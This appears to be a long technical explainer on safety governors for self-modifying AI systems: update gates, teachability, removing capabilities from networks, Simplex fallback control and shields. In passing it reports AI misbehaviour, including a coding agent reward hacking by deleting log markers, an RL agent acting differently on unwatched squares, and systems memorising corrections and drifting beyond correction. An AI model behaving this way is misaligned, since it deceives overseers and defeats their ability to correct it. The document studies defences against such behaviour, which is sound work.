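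The margin also limits how many changes the system can adopt. Every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, so the number of changes can't exceed the gap between the starting error and the lowest error available in the family, divided by τ. If those errors are 20% and 5% and τ is 0.01, the limit is 0.15/0.01 = 15 changes. Repeated tests on the same validation set impose a tighter limit. With K = 50 and a million examples, each change must remove about 2.5 points of observed error, so an error rate of 20% allows at most eight changes. With 10,000 examples, it allows only one. Reducing τ to 0.001 would raise the paper's limit to 150, but would raise the limit of eight only to twelve.

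A Two-Gate system with a fixed family and margin will eventually stop accepting changes, which conflicts with another standard for a good gate. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires a gate to keep accepting improvements indefinitely while holding the total risk down. Wang and colleagues suggest raising K in proportion to the square root of the number of training examples. This gives a separate guarantee for each amount of data, but no single guarantee for an endless run. Whether K is fixed or raised, the final rule is close to the best in the class where the system stopped, but another class in the permitted family may contain a better one.

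The guarantee holds even if the same validation examples are reused, provided the designer fixed the family and the thresholds before seeing those examples and the system cannot loosen the gate. Cruder gates can do much worse. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) found that when a gate accepted any update that raised the validation score, 45.59% of the accepted updates were inferior on average.

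Wang and colleagues tried the rule on a polynomial classifier with 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and degrees up to 30. They flipped 35% of the labels at random. A permissive policy, which accepted extra capacity unless the training error rose, ended with a 40.9% error rate on new data, compared with 35.0% under the capped policy.

That experiment is weak evidence for the theorem's version of the gate. With a cap of 31 and 60 validation examples, setting c to 1 would require a gain of more than 100 percentage points, so no candidate could pass. The researchers set it to 0.1, which makes ε about 7.5 points. But even for one fixed rule with a true error rate of 35%, the observed rate would be off by more than that in about a fifth of samples of 60, so the stated 95% confidence doesn't hold. The cap may also have made no difference. If the researchers counted capacity as degree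 plus one, a cap of 31 allowed every degree they tried, and only the validation test could reject candidates.

### Do the assumptions fit real systems?

Worst-case bounds can't explain why large neural networks often predict well on new data even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. For one common type of network, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of weights times its logarithm. A small network with a million weights would have a capacity of about 14 million if the unknown constant were again 1. Reducing ε to 5 points would then take about 5.5 billion validation examples, and the gate would still require a gain of more than 10 points. The Two-Gate rule is therefore better suited to small families, such as a few adjustable settings on approved modules, than to new networks trained overnight.

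By the "only if" half of the theorem, a robot with unlimited capacity has no guarantee of learning in every possible warehouse, but it may still learn well in the one where it works. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) points out that negative results about distribution-free learning can rest on artificial, deliberately awkward distributions. The coin-toss warehouse is one such distribution.

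Wang and colleagues reply that self-modification compounds the risk. One oversized network may generalise well, but an agent that expands its capacity over hundreds of edits can drift until ordinary training no longer protects it. This is plausible. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites research in which automatically rewriting agents' harnesses (the prompts, tools and rules around a model) led to severe overfitting. The polynomial experiment doesn't settle the matter for large networks, though, because its classifier has little in common with them. Wang and colleagues advise tracking a stand-in for capacity, such as the number of weights, the size of a search collection or the number of tools. Such a count supports the guarantee only if somebody has shown that it limits the whole union, as their paper's later correction acknowledges.

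Other kinds of bound depend more on the model that training produced and less on the worst rule in its family. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies such a bound to language models that grade other models' answers. A designer who used the data to choose a prompt must count that choice towards the complexity of the model. The guarantee covers one fixed source of answers. If the model that writes them, its sampling settings or the mix of prompts changes, the designer must recalculate the bound on fresh labelled examples. If the judge were grading a self-modifying agent, the agent's own updates could make the guarantee out of date.

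The Two-Gate rule has the same weakness, because it assumes that all examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The robot's camera images are not independent, since each frame resembles the one before. The distribution also changes once the fourth module starts using narrow aisles, where the robot meets shelf edges and blind corners that were rare in the old validation set. The gain measured on that set may then be a poor estimate of the gain in the new driving conditions, even if the capacity never changed.

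A family of rules can be easy to learn and still contain dangerous ones. The one-parameter family "slow down if a person is within k metres" has the lowest capacity of any family that offers a choice, but with k = 0 the robot never slows down for anyone. The gate would install that rule if the validation score rewarded fast trips and took no account of people. Limiting capacity limits how far the measured score can be from its true value, but it doesn't ensure that the score measures safety.

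### Keeping a system correctable

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a system is unsafe if its own modifications have left it unable to learn from correction, even if it passes every current test. A system that behaves well now may still need correction later, when the law, the warehouse or its owners' wishes change. Wang et al. call the ability to keep learning from correction *teachability*.

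Suppose the robot has driven too close to people in wheelchairs, and its supervisors label 20 recordings to show what it should have done. A system with moderate capacity may have to change its general rule about people to fit these labels, but one with enormous capacity can memorise the 20 recordings as exceptions and drive as before everywhere else. The supervisors would still see a perfect score on their corrections. A cap makes such memorisation less likely by keeping the system's capacity in proportion to the number of corrections people can supply.

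A cap on capacity does not prevent three other kinds of failure. First, capacity can become too small. If the robot simplifies its vision until wheelchairs and trolleys look the same, no number of labelled recordings will teach it the difference. Second, the training procedure can fail, for instance if the system gives human corrections less and less weight compared with delivery times. Third, the rule that selects changes may start rejecting any edit that would make the system easier to correct.

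The paper therefore proposes a *learnability floor* alongside the cap. Before accepting a candidate, the governor would apply a fixed batch of corrections to a copy of it and measure how much the copy's behaviour improves on related cases outside the batch. It would reject the candidate if the improvement fell below a set threshold. The designer could also reserve some adjustable weights for corrections, so that ordinary training can't use them up.

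Wang and colleagues tested part of the idea on a small artificial task. They stopped training one classifier when its step sizes added up to a fixed limit of 2.40, and let another continue to 5.76. Accuracy on familiar data was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the average gap between test and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058. After both classifiers received the same corrections, accuracy on separate correction data rose by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second. That difference is much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33 points. The researchers present the study as a toy illustration, and for now the case for teachability depends more on the argument than on these results.

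Some designers prefer hard limits, such as a brake that works whatever the robot has learned. Wang and colleagues accept that these are often the best immediate protection, but a brake can't help the robot learn a new rule. They also concede that keeping a system teachable may reduce its performance, and compare this loss to the braking distance a driver leaves in case of surprises.

Teachability can also do harm, depending on who or what teaches the system. The customer-service agent was easy to teach, but it learned the wrong lesson when it came to associate refunds with good ratings. A learnability floor would have to test whether the system responds to authorised corrections without giving every other source of feedback the same influence.

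## Restricting modules and circuits inside a neural network

A designer may want to forbid a particular function, which a cap on capacity doesn't do. For example, the designer may want to stop the warehouse robot driving in narrow aisles while it keeps learning everywhere else. If each module is a separate network, the governor can block the narrow-aisle module from loading. If one large network does all the driving, there is no separate module to block. That network learned about narrow aisles from the same logs as everything else, and it probably uses many of the same weights for both.

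Forbidding a function inside such a network requires locating the weights that perform it and removing them without breaking other functions. The rest of the network must also not contain a second version of the function or rebuild one during later training.

Researchers have had only modest success in finding *circuits*, sets of connected units that perform an identifiable function, in trained networks. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly, perhaps because the exact circuit is hard to identify after training. Designers can avoid the search by working with parts whose boundaries they already know, such as the experts in a mixture-of-experts network, add-on adapters, or a region set aside before training.

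### Masking an expert

Many layers of a mixture-of-experts network contain small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them to process each piece of input. The router scores every expert and picks the highest-scoring ones. It turns their scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

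To forbid an expert, the governor replaces its score with minus infinity before the router picks. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the expert's weight is exactly zero. Suppose the robot's network has a layer with four experts, the router uses the best two, and the governor masks expert A because it is the most active one in narrow aisles. For one camera image, the numbers might be:

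| Expert | Score | Softmax before | Weight in top two before | Softmax after masking A | Weight in top two after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 51% | 62% | 0% | – |
| B | 1.5 | 31% | 38% | 63% | 73% |
| C | 0.5 | 11% | – | 23% | 27% |
| D | 0.0 | 7% | – | 14% | – |

The governor masks expert A before the router chooses, so that the router picks C instead and the two weights still add up to 100%. If the governor removed A only after the router had chosen A and B, expert B would run alone with a weight of 38%, and the layer's output would be weaker than what later layers were trained on.

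The mask guarantees that A's weights cannot affect the output, but the robot may still drive into narrow aisles. B and C now process the same image, and if they have learned enough about narrow aisles, the robot will behave as before. This is more likely in real networks. The two models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) each have 40 such layers of 256 experts, so a complete list of permitted experts would have 10,240 entries. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every input and is unaffected by a router mask.

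In one test, Jin and colleagues deleted eight randomly chosen experts from every layer of one of these models. Its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge fell from 79.4% to an average of 78.9% over five random selections. Either the deleted experts contributed little to these answers or the remaining experts compensated for their loss. A governor could therefore mask a few experts with little loss of performance, but this might barely restrict the model.

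Masking an expert has almost the same effect on behaviour as deleting it. Where Jin and colleagues measured both, the scores agreed within one standard error. But a masked expert is still in the model file, and anyone who can edit the mask can re-enable it.

### Is safety behaviour concentrated in a few experts?

A governor might also protect certain experts from change, such as those that make a language model refuse harmful requests. It could do so only if refusal depends on a reasonably small and stable set of experts.

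How much the handling of harmful prompts is concentrated in a few experts seems to vary from model to model. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares how often routers send harmful and harmless prompts to each expert. The differences are concentrated in relatively few experts in OLMoE, whose router picks 8 of 64 experts, and in a model labelled OSS, whose router picks 4 of 32. Mixtral, whose router picks 2 of 8, shows much less sign of specialised safety experts. The entropy of the differences, which is higher when they are spread more evenly, is 3.17 for Mixtral, 1.66 for OLMoE and 1.42 for the OSS model. The paper suggests that a network with a few large experts needs each of them to do many jobs.

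These figures show where harmful prompts are routed, which is weaker evidence than showing that the experts there cause the refusal. *SAFEx* (2025), an analytical framework for finding safety-critical experts, includes a step that validates what each expert does. It also warns that routing patterns are sensitive to variations in the input. An expert that looks important on one set of prompts may therefore not look important on another.

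*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a defence that ranks experts by differences in their activation and concentrates safety training on those at the top. In OLMoE and a Qwen model, it worked best with about 10–15% of the experts in each layer, or six to ten of OLMoE's 64. Using fewer experts made the safety training less effective, while using more reduced general performance and made the model refuse more harmless requests. Safety behaviour in these two models is therefore fairly concentrated, but a governor could not protect it by locking just one or two experts. The attention layers, which the ranking leaves out, may also contribute.

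### An approved list of adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a large network's behaviour while the network's own weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, giving W + sBA, where s sets the strength. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, a rank-16 adapter stores 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores W exactly, so adapters are easy to separate from the rest of the network.

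For each query, *LoRAWeaver* (2026) chooses among the adapters in its library. It estimates how each adapter would respond, compares that response with a stored prototype of the adapter, and combines the top-ranked adapters. It repeats this choice at every point in the network where adapters attach, and one 7-billion-weight model has 64 such points. An approved list would remove forbidden adapters before the ranking, much as a router mask removes an expert, and would have to apply at every point.

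Some adapter libraries grow without a list of approved adapters. *GRAFT* (2026) adds each newly trained adapter to its library, where later tasks can retrieve it. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) builds its registry from the adapters' metadata, so a new adapter needs no change to the agent's logic. In both systems, storing an adapter also approves it. A governor would let the proposer add adapters to the library but let only the gate add them to the approved list. The gate would also need to test the adapters' behaviour, because their documentation can be wrong. *GRAFT*, for example, ranks its public adapters by descriptions and keywords that a language model wrote from their documentation.

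The list must identify each approved adapter exactly. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) argues that a service needs to tie approval to the model bytes, configuration and adapter state that the running system accepts. If the list held only the name "narrow-aisles-v2", a proposer could save new weights under that name. To prevent this, the list can store a cryptographic hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if any byte changes, and the system can check the hash whenever it loads the adapter. Each entry should also name the base model, because *GRAFT* can transfer an adapter from one base model to another, and tests on the old base are little guide to how the adapter will behave on the new one.

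Like the robot's modules, adapters that pass their tests individually may still cause trouble together. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that performance generally fell when they switched on more than one LoRA adapter at a time. Twenty approved adapters can form 190 pairs, so a governor may have to limit which ones run together. *PermDoRA* (2026) merges adapters for different subjects into one shared adapter, under a policy on who may use what. Merging makes control harder still, because if the governor later withdrew approval from one of the original adapters, somebody would have to redo the merge.

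*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) recommends training adapters independently because this makes them easier to isolate and audit. Its system trains one kind of adapter on raw private data and another on masked or noisy versions, then loads whichever kind the policy allows for a request. An approved list of adapters is well suited to this problem if the private data never reached the base model, since the list can't block anything the base model can already do.

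### Training a function into a removable part

Gradient routing creates the boundary during training. Normally, the training program computes a gradient for each training example and uses it to adjust all the weights to reduce the error. The gradient is a set of numbers that indicates how changing each weight would affect the error. Gradient routing multiplies chosen gradients by a mask, where a value of 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it. On the robot, designers could let recordings of narrow aisles update only one reserved part of the network, then delete that part after training.

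Cloud and colleagues limited which parts of a network a training example could update, without changing the network's output for that example. They replaced a unit's output a with m × a + (1 − m) × a′, where a′ has the same value as a but passes no gradient backwards. If a is 3 and m is 0, the next layer still receives 3, but the example doesn't update any earlier weights through that unit.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0–4 to the first half of those numbers and 5–9 to the second. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could redraw 5–9 but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. They also trained a language model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove the topic of forests and trees, which a fifth of the stories were about.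 When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed the topic better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

A larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, gave more mixed results. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments connected with virology, such as "DNA" and "influenza", to a small region. Deleting that region initially harmed general ability more than biology, raising the model's prediction loss by 1.94 on general web text and 1.69 on biology texts. A short repair on general text, followed by retraining on two biology passages, restored most of the performance. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level for biology and 0.03 above it for general text, so the deletion had removed something specific to biology, but the lasting effect was small.

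The biology loss stayed almost as high when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation. They attribute this to *absorption*, in which routing a few examples to a region creates features there that are also useful for related examples. Those features are active on the related examples and reduce the error, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

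Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Labelled examples of the unwanted subject update only the reserved weights. Some of the ordinary examples run with the reserved weights set to zero, so the network must learn to work without them. Examples that might or might not concern the unwanted subject train the network as usual.

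They tested absorption on a 64-million-weight model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens (words or parts of words), unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was less than 1%. Leakage stayed at or below about 2% when they left up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

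The researchers trained a second model, with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then measured how much retraining restored that knowledge. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to unwanted text, recovered in 50 steps. The model with the deleted region took 350 steps, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. Those 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology text, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the original training data. The deletion method required the equivalent of 5–6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

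*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found a larger loss in performance. It used gradient masking to confine memorised passages to certain neurons, and the model performed worse than a standard one even with those neurons in place. Removing them did further damage, which grew as training went on. The results may differ partly because a memorised passage shares its grammar and vocabulary with other text, whereas Spanish is easier to tell apart from English. Shilov and colleagues' practice of training with the reserved weights switched off may also help.

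### Removable modules in larger models

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once in models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject next to the main part of every layer. A text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the main part. The operator switches that module off for users who shouldn't have access to virology knowledge. The researchers tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

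The researchers report GRAM's results as a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training, its ratio for virology is 0.5. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories, 0.95 on the topics it kept and 0.77 on the topics it removed. Brief retraining raised the score on removed topics to 0.86. Separate models that never saw those topics scored almost the same, with 0.78 before retraining and 0.87 after. The ratios for removed topics are high because most of what a small model learns about one kind of children's story carries over to others. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened at larger scales, although the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once each.

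The designer must choose how often restricted text updates the main part. In the children's-story test, raising this probability from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04. But it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, or 0.97 after retraining. More sharing between subjects improves the model's performance but reduces how much a governor can remove.

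GRAM's advantage was clearest when half the training data had no labels. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both a filtered model and LoRA adapters on a filtered base, because those methods had to treat unlabelled virology as ordinary text. Several GRAM modules could also run together without loss, which the adapters could not, though Roland and colleagues don't know why. They didn't test whether the separation remains after the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

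Jin and colleagues tested this, and their method also works on models that are already trained. They add eight experts to each mixture-of-experts layer, copied from the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text. They then train only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text, and the router learns to send each kind of text to the experts trained on it.

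After the new experts were deleted, three models still scored 63–70% on the biology test, compared with 79–83% originally and 25% for guessing. Much of the knowledge remained in the old experts, the attention layers and other parts that the procedure had not changed. The researchers therefore applied RMU lightly as a final step, which brought the scores down to 30–34%.

The whole procedure lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of the decline in each of the three models. Removing knowledge sometimes also harmed less related abilities. When the researchers removed cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4, its score on mathematical word problems dropped from 71.4% to 53.6%, though later training on general material brought it back to 69.9%.

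### When the network keeps learning

A governor for a self-modifying system has to know whether a removed function stays away while training continues. Jin and colleagues trained their models on another 250 million tokens of general instructions, leaving out the life-science material. These are the scores on the biology test:

| Model | Original | After removal | Trained with the experts attached, then removed | Trained after removal | RMU alone, then trained |
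|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 60.8% |

During further training with the removable experts attached, the router kept sending them the relevant text, so removing them afterwards also removed much of what they had learned from it. Scores rose much further when the training took place after the experts had been removed. The paper's headline result for Qwen3.5, 42.8%, therefore applies when the developer controls the later training. The 63.0% result is closer to what someone would get by downloading the public version and training it further.

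If a governor deletes a function once and the network then keeps learning, some of that function is likely to return. A better approach would be to keep the forbidden part attached during each round of training and remove it before the new version is deployed. The training copy would still have the dangerous ability, so it would need guarding.

Few studies have restricted a network's circuits with a governor while the network keeps changing itself. Much of the case for such governors rests on models that people trained, cut and tested once. In the language-model experiments above, researchers chose the data, the labels and the boundaries. A system that could add its own layers or relabel its own training data might rebuild a function outside the reserved part, and these experiments didn't test that.

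The closest cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk around a five-by-five grid and reach a diamond but not a ghost. In some episodes, the supervisor couldn't see which one the agent had reached, and the agent could tell which squares the supervisor was watching. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts on watched squares and to seek out nearby ghosts elsewhere. With gradient routing, the supervised episodes trained separate expert modules for diamonds and ghosts. Using only the diamond expert, the agent did about as well with 5% supervision as the other methods did with 30%. The method requires the remaining expert to act sensibly by itself, which is easier to achieve on a small grid than in a more complex setting such as a warehouse.

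*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, where a system earns reward without doing the intended task, as the coding agent did when it deleted the log markers. The hacks that a monitor detects train an adapter that the developers later remove. A hack that the monitor misses earns a high reward and updates both that adapter and the one they keep. Absorption may limit the damage if the removable adapter already makes such hacks likely, because the kept adapter then has less to learn from them. But removal sometimes failed, and in exploratory tests on toy tasks the updates didn't separate between the adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found in their language model.

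## Switching between modules at run time with a trusted fallback

A governor that can't remove an unwanted function from a network can still limit when the network controls the system. The warehouse robot's fourth module may have unwanted behaviors that testing missed, but they won't cause a collision if the braking controller always takes over while there is still room to stop.

### The Simplex architecture

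The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, explains it as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has four parts:

- The *high-performance controller* does the work. It can be a neural network that nobody is able to verify.
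- The *fallback controller* is simple enough for engineers to verify, though it usually does the job less well.
- The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the fallback controller, if it took over at once, could keep the system safe from then on.
- The *switching rule* applies at every check. If the high-performance controller's command could take the system out of the recoverable set before the next check, the fallback controller takes over.

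The recoverable set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can stop it in time.

Suppose the robot is in the recoverable set at one check. If the module's command is certain to keep it there until the next check, the module stays in charge. Otherwise the braking controller takes over, which keeps the robot in the set by definition. Either way, the robot is still in the set at the next check, and the same reasoning applies. The argument doesn't depend on how the module chose its command, so it also holds for a human driver or a random number generator.

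The design is attractive for systems that modify themselves because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the high-performance controller changes. The proposer could therefore retrain the robot's modules every night without affecting the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the high-performance controller. With a very poor module, the robot would stay safe but spend most of its time braking.

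*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) lists three things engineers still have to verify. Faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the switching software. The fallback must run on time, even if the network is using most of the processor. It must also work despite every fault the designers have assumed could happen. The first condition is harder to meet when the system can edit its own code.

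Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal controller runs complex software that was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had more than 25 years of service. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle. The high-performance controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016. The jet lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up.

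### How close may the robot get?

Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s². Stopping from 2 m/s takes 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre, so the robot is in the recoverable set if the obstacle is more than 1 metre away. But the learned module needs a wider margin, because the governor can't intervene between checks.

Let v be the robot's speed, a its greatest acceleration, b its braking rate and T the time between checks. In the worst case, the module accelerates for the whole interval. The robot then covers vT + ½aT² and reaches a speed of v + aT before it starts to brake. The learned module may therefore stay in charge only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

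d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

With the robot's numbers, this gives:

| Time between checks | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.205 m | 2.1²/4 = 1.103 m | 1.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.125 m | 2.5²/4 = 1.563 m | 2.69 m |
| 1 s | 2.5 m | 3²/4 = 2.25 m | 4.75 m |

Checking less often is just as safe, but it restricts the module more. With 1.5 metres of clear floor ahead, the module can drive at up to 2.16 m/s if the governor checks every 0.1 seconds, but only 1.24 m/s if it checks every 0.5 seconds.

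The governor can recover some of that freedom by using the module's actual command. If the command is to hold the robot's speed at 2 m/s for the next half second, the robot will cover 1 metre and need another metre to stop, so the limit falls from 2.69 metres to 2 metres. The governor then relies on the motors to carry out the command.

Moving obstacles raise the limit. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s and doesn't stop. With checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot may take 1.15 seconds to stop, and the person covers 1.73 metres in that time, so the limit rises from 1.31 metres to 3.03. With checks every half second, it rises to 5.31 metres, and the learned module would rarely be allowed to drive at full speed in a busy warehouse.

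### Retraining while the fallback drives

In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control until someone re-enabled the other controller by hand. A warehouse robot built this way would stop at its first close call and wait for an engineer. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for returning control to the neural network controller and a procedure that retrains the network while the fallback is in control.

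While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, but they are not carried out. A simulator predicts the state each action would have led to one step later. Actions that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set receive a large penalty, and the others receive a score for performance. The training program uses these results to update the network's weights, so the network can learn from dangerous actions without taking them.

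The researchers tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its fallback controller braked to a stop, turned to a safe heading chosen at random and drove on until the network could take over again. Over 10,000 runs, the fallback had to step in during 456, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. The researchers then tested several versions of the network from the same 1,000 starting positions without retraining them further. They ended a run if the network proposed an unrecoverable action:

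| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Original network | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training. Retraining is probably more efficient because it concentrates on places the rover actually visits, including those where its network had failed. However, the obstacles were in the same positions throughout training and testing, so the table doesn't show how much the rover would improve in an unfamiliar layout.

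The intermediate versions were worse in some ways. After 20,000 updates, more runs timed out than before and the average score was slightly lower. The switching rule keeps the rover safe with any of these networks, but it doesn't establish that the latest is an improvement. To check for improvement, the governor would need to test the retrained network before admitting it.

The second system was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained its network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting points, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

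The artificial pancreas has a weaker fallback than the rover because switching off the insulin pump doesn't remove insulin the patient has already received. The switching rule therefore has to allow for the continuing effect of earlier doses, which Phan and colleagues could do because they had a mathematical model of the patient's blood sugar.

### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a *shield* that blocks a learner's unsafe actions from the start of training. The shield can remove unsafe actions from the list before the learner chooses, much as a router mask removes an expert before the router picks. It can also act after the learner chooses, replacing the action only if it is unsafe.

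One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learner looks for the cheapest way to keep the water hot.

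The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 93 could add 6 litres in three seconds and bring the level to 99, but opening it at 94 could fill the tank. Closing the valve commits the tank to losing up to 3 litres, so the shield doesn't let the learner close it below 4 litres. A filter that considered only the next second would act too late in both cases.

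The program computes such limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It combines the safety rules with a rough model of the tank, which gives 602 possible states. It marks every state that breaks a rule as losing. Then it also marks as losing any state in which every available action could lead to a losing state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield forbids only actions that could lead to a losing state, so it leaves the learner as much freedom as the rules and the model allow.

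In a simulated car, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing without changing the learner's performance. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the learner found the best route with only one version of the shield. That version let the learner rank three actions, carried out the first safe one and didn't punish the learner for the others.

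A learner may come to depend on its shield, since training does little to discourage mistakes that the shield always corrects. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that replaces actions must stay in place after training. Phan and colleagues tested pendulum-balancing networks without one. Some had trained only on safe actions, because the fallback replaced every unrecoverable action and the network learned from the replacement. Others had learned from their own unrecoverable actions, which were penalized. When both groups ran without the shield from 1,000 starting positions, the first proposed an unrecoverable action every time and the second never did. A governor should therefore record the actions the learner proposed as well as those the shield allowed.

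*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) recommends recording the fallback's own actions as training data during retraining, because this requires no simulation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the pendulum result, since the 2022 design starts with stored examples from the network's original training, whereas the pendulum networks had trained on safe actions from the beginning.

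Building the model has been one of the main obstacles to using shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically for a family of small grid worlds and computes the shield once, before training. In one world, the floor is slippery and an agent can slide into lava whatever it does, so the software calculates probabilities and the user sets a threshold. The software can generate the model because the grid world is itself a program with known rules, but nobody has a comparable program for a whole warehouse.

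### When safe modules become unstable together

Switching can itself cause problems. Suppose the governor has approved two modules that keep the robot on a painted line. If the robot is x centimetres to one side and moving sideways at v centimetres per second, each module gives it a sideways acceleration of −kx − 0.2v. The first term pulls it back towards the line and the second slows its sideways motion. The gentle module uses k = 1 and the firm module k = 4.

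Either module works by itself. If something knocks the robot off the line, it swings out, comes back more slowly than it left, and eventually settles. But suppose the governor reacts late. It calls in the firm module when the robot is farthest from the line, and returns to the gentle one as soon as the robot is back. For a robot that leaves the line at 10 cm/s, the first swing looks like this:

| Steering | Farthest distance | Speed on return |
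|---|---|---|
| Gentle module only | 8.6 cm | 7.3 cm/s |
| Firm module only | 4.6 cm | 8.5 cm/s |
| Gentle going out, firm coming back | 8.6 cm | 15.9 cm/s |

The gentle module lets the robot drift a long way, and the firm module then pulls it back hard. The robot returns to the line faster than it left, so the next swing is larger. It returns from the second swing at 25.3 cm/s, and after five swings it is moving ten times as fast as at the start. Testing each module alone would not have revealed these growing swings.

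*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) surveys the conditions under which switching is stable. One way to keep a system stable is to switch slowly. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains that each switch can inject energy into the system, which a stable controller will dissipate if it has enough time. Engineers can enforce slow switching with a *minimum dwell time*, the shortest time each module must stay active before the next switch.

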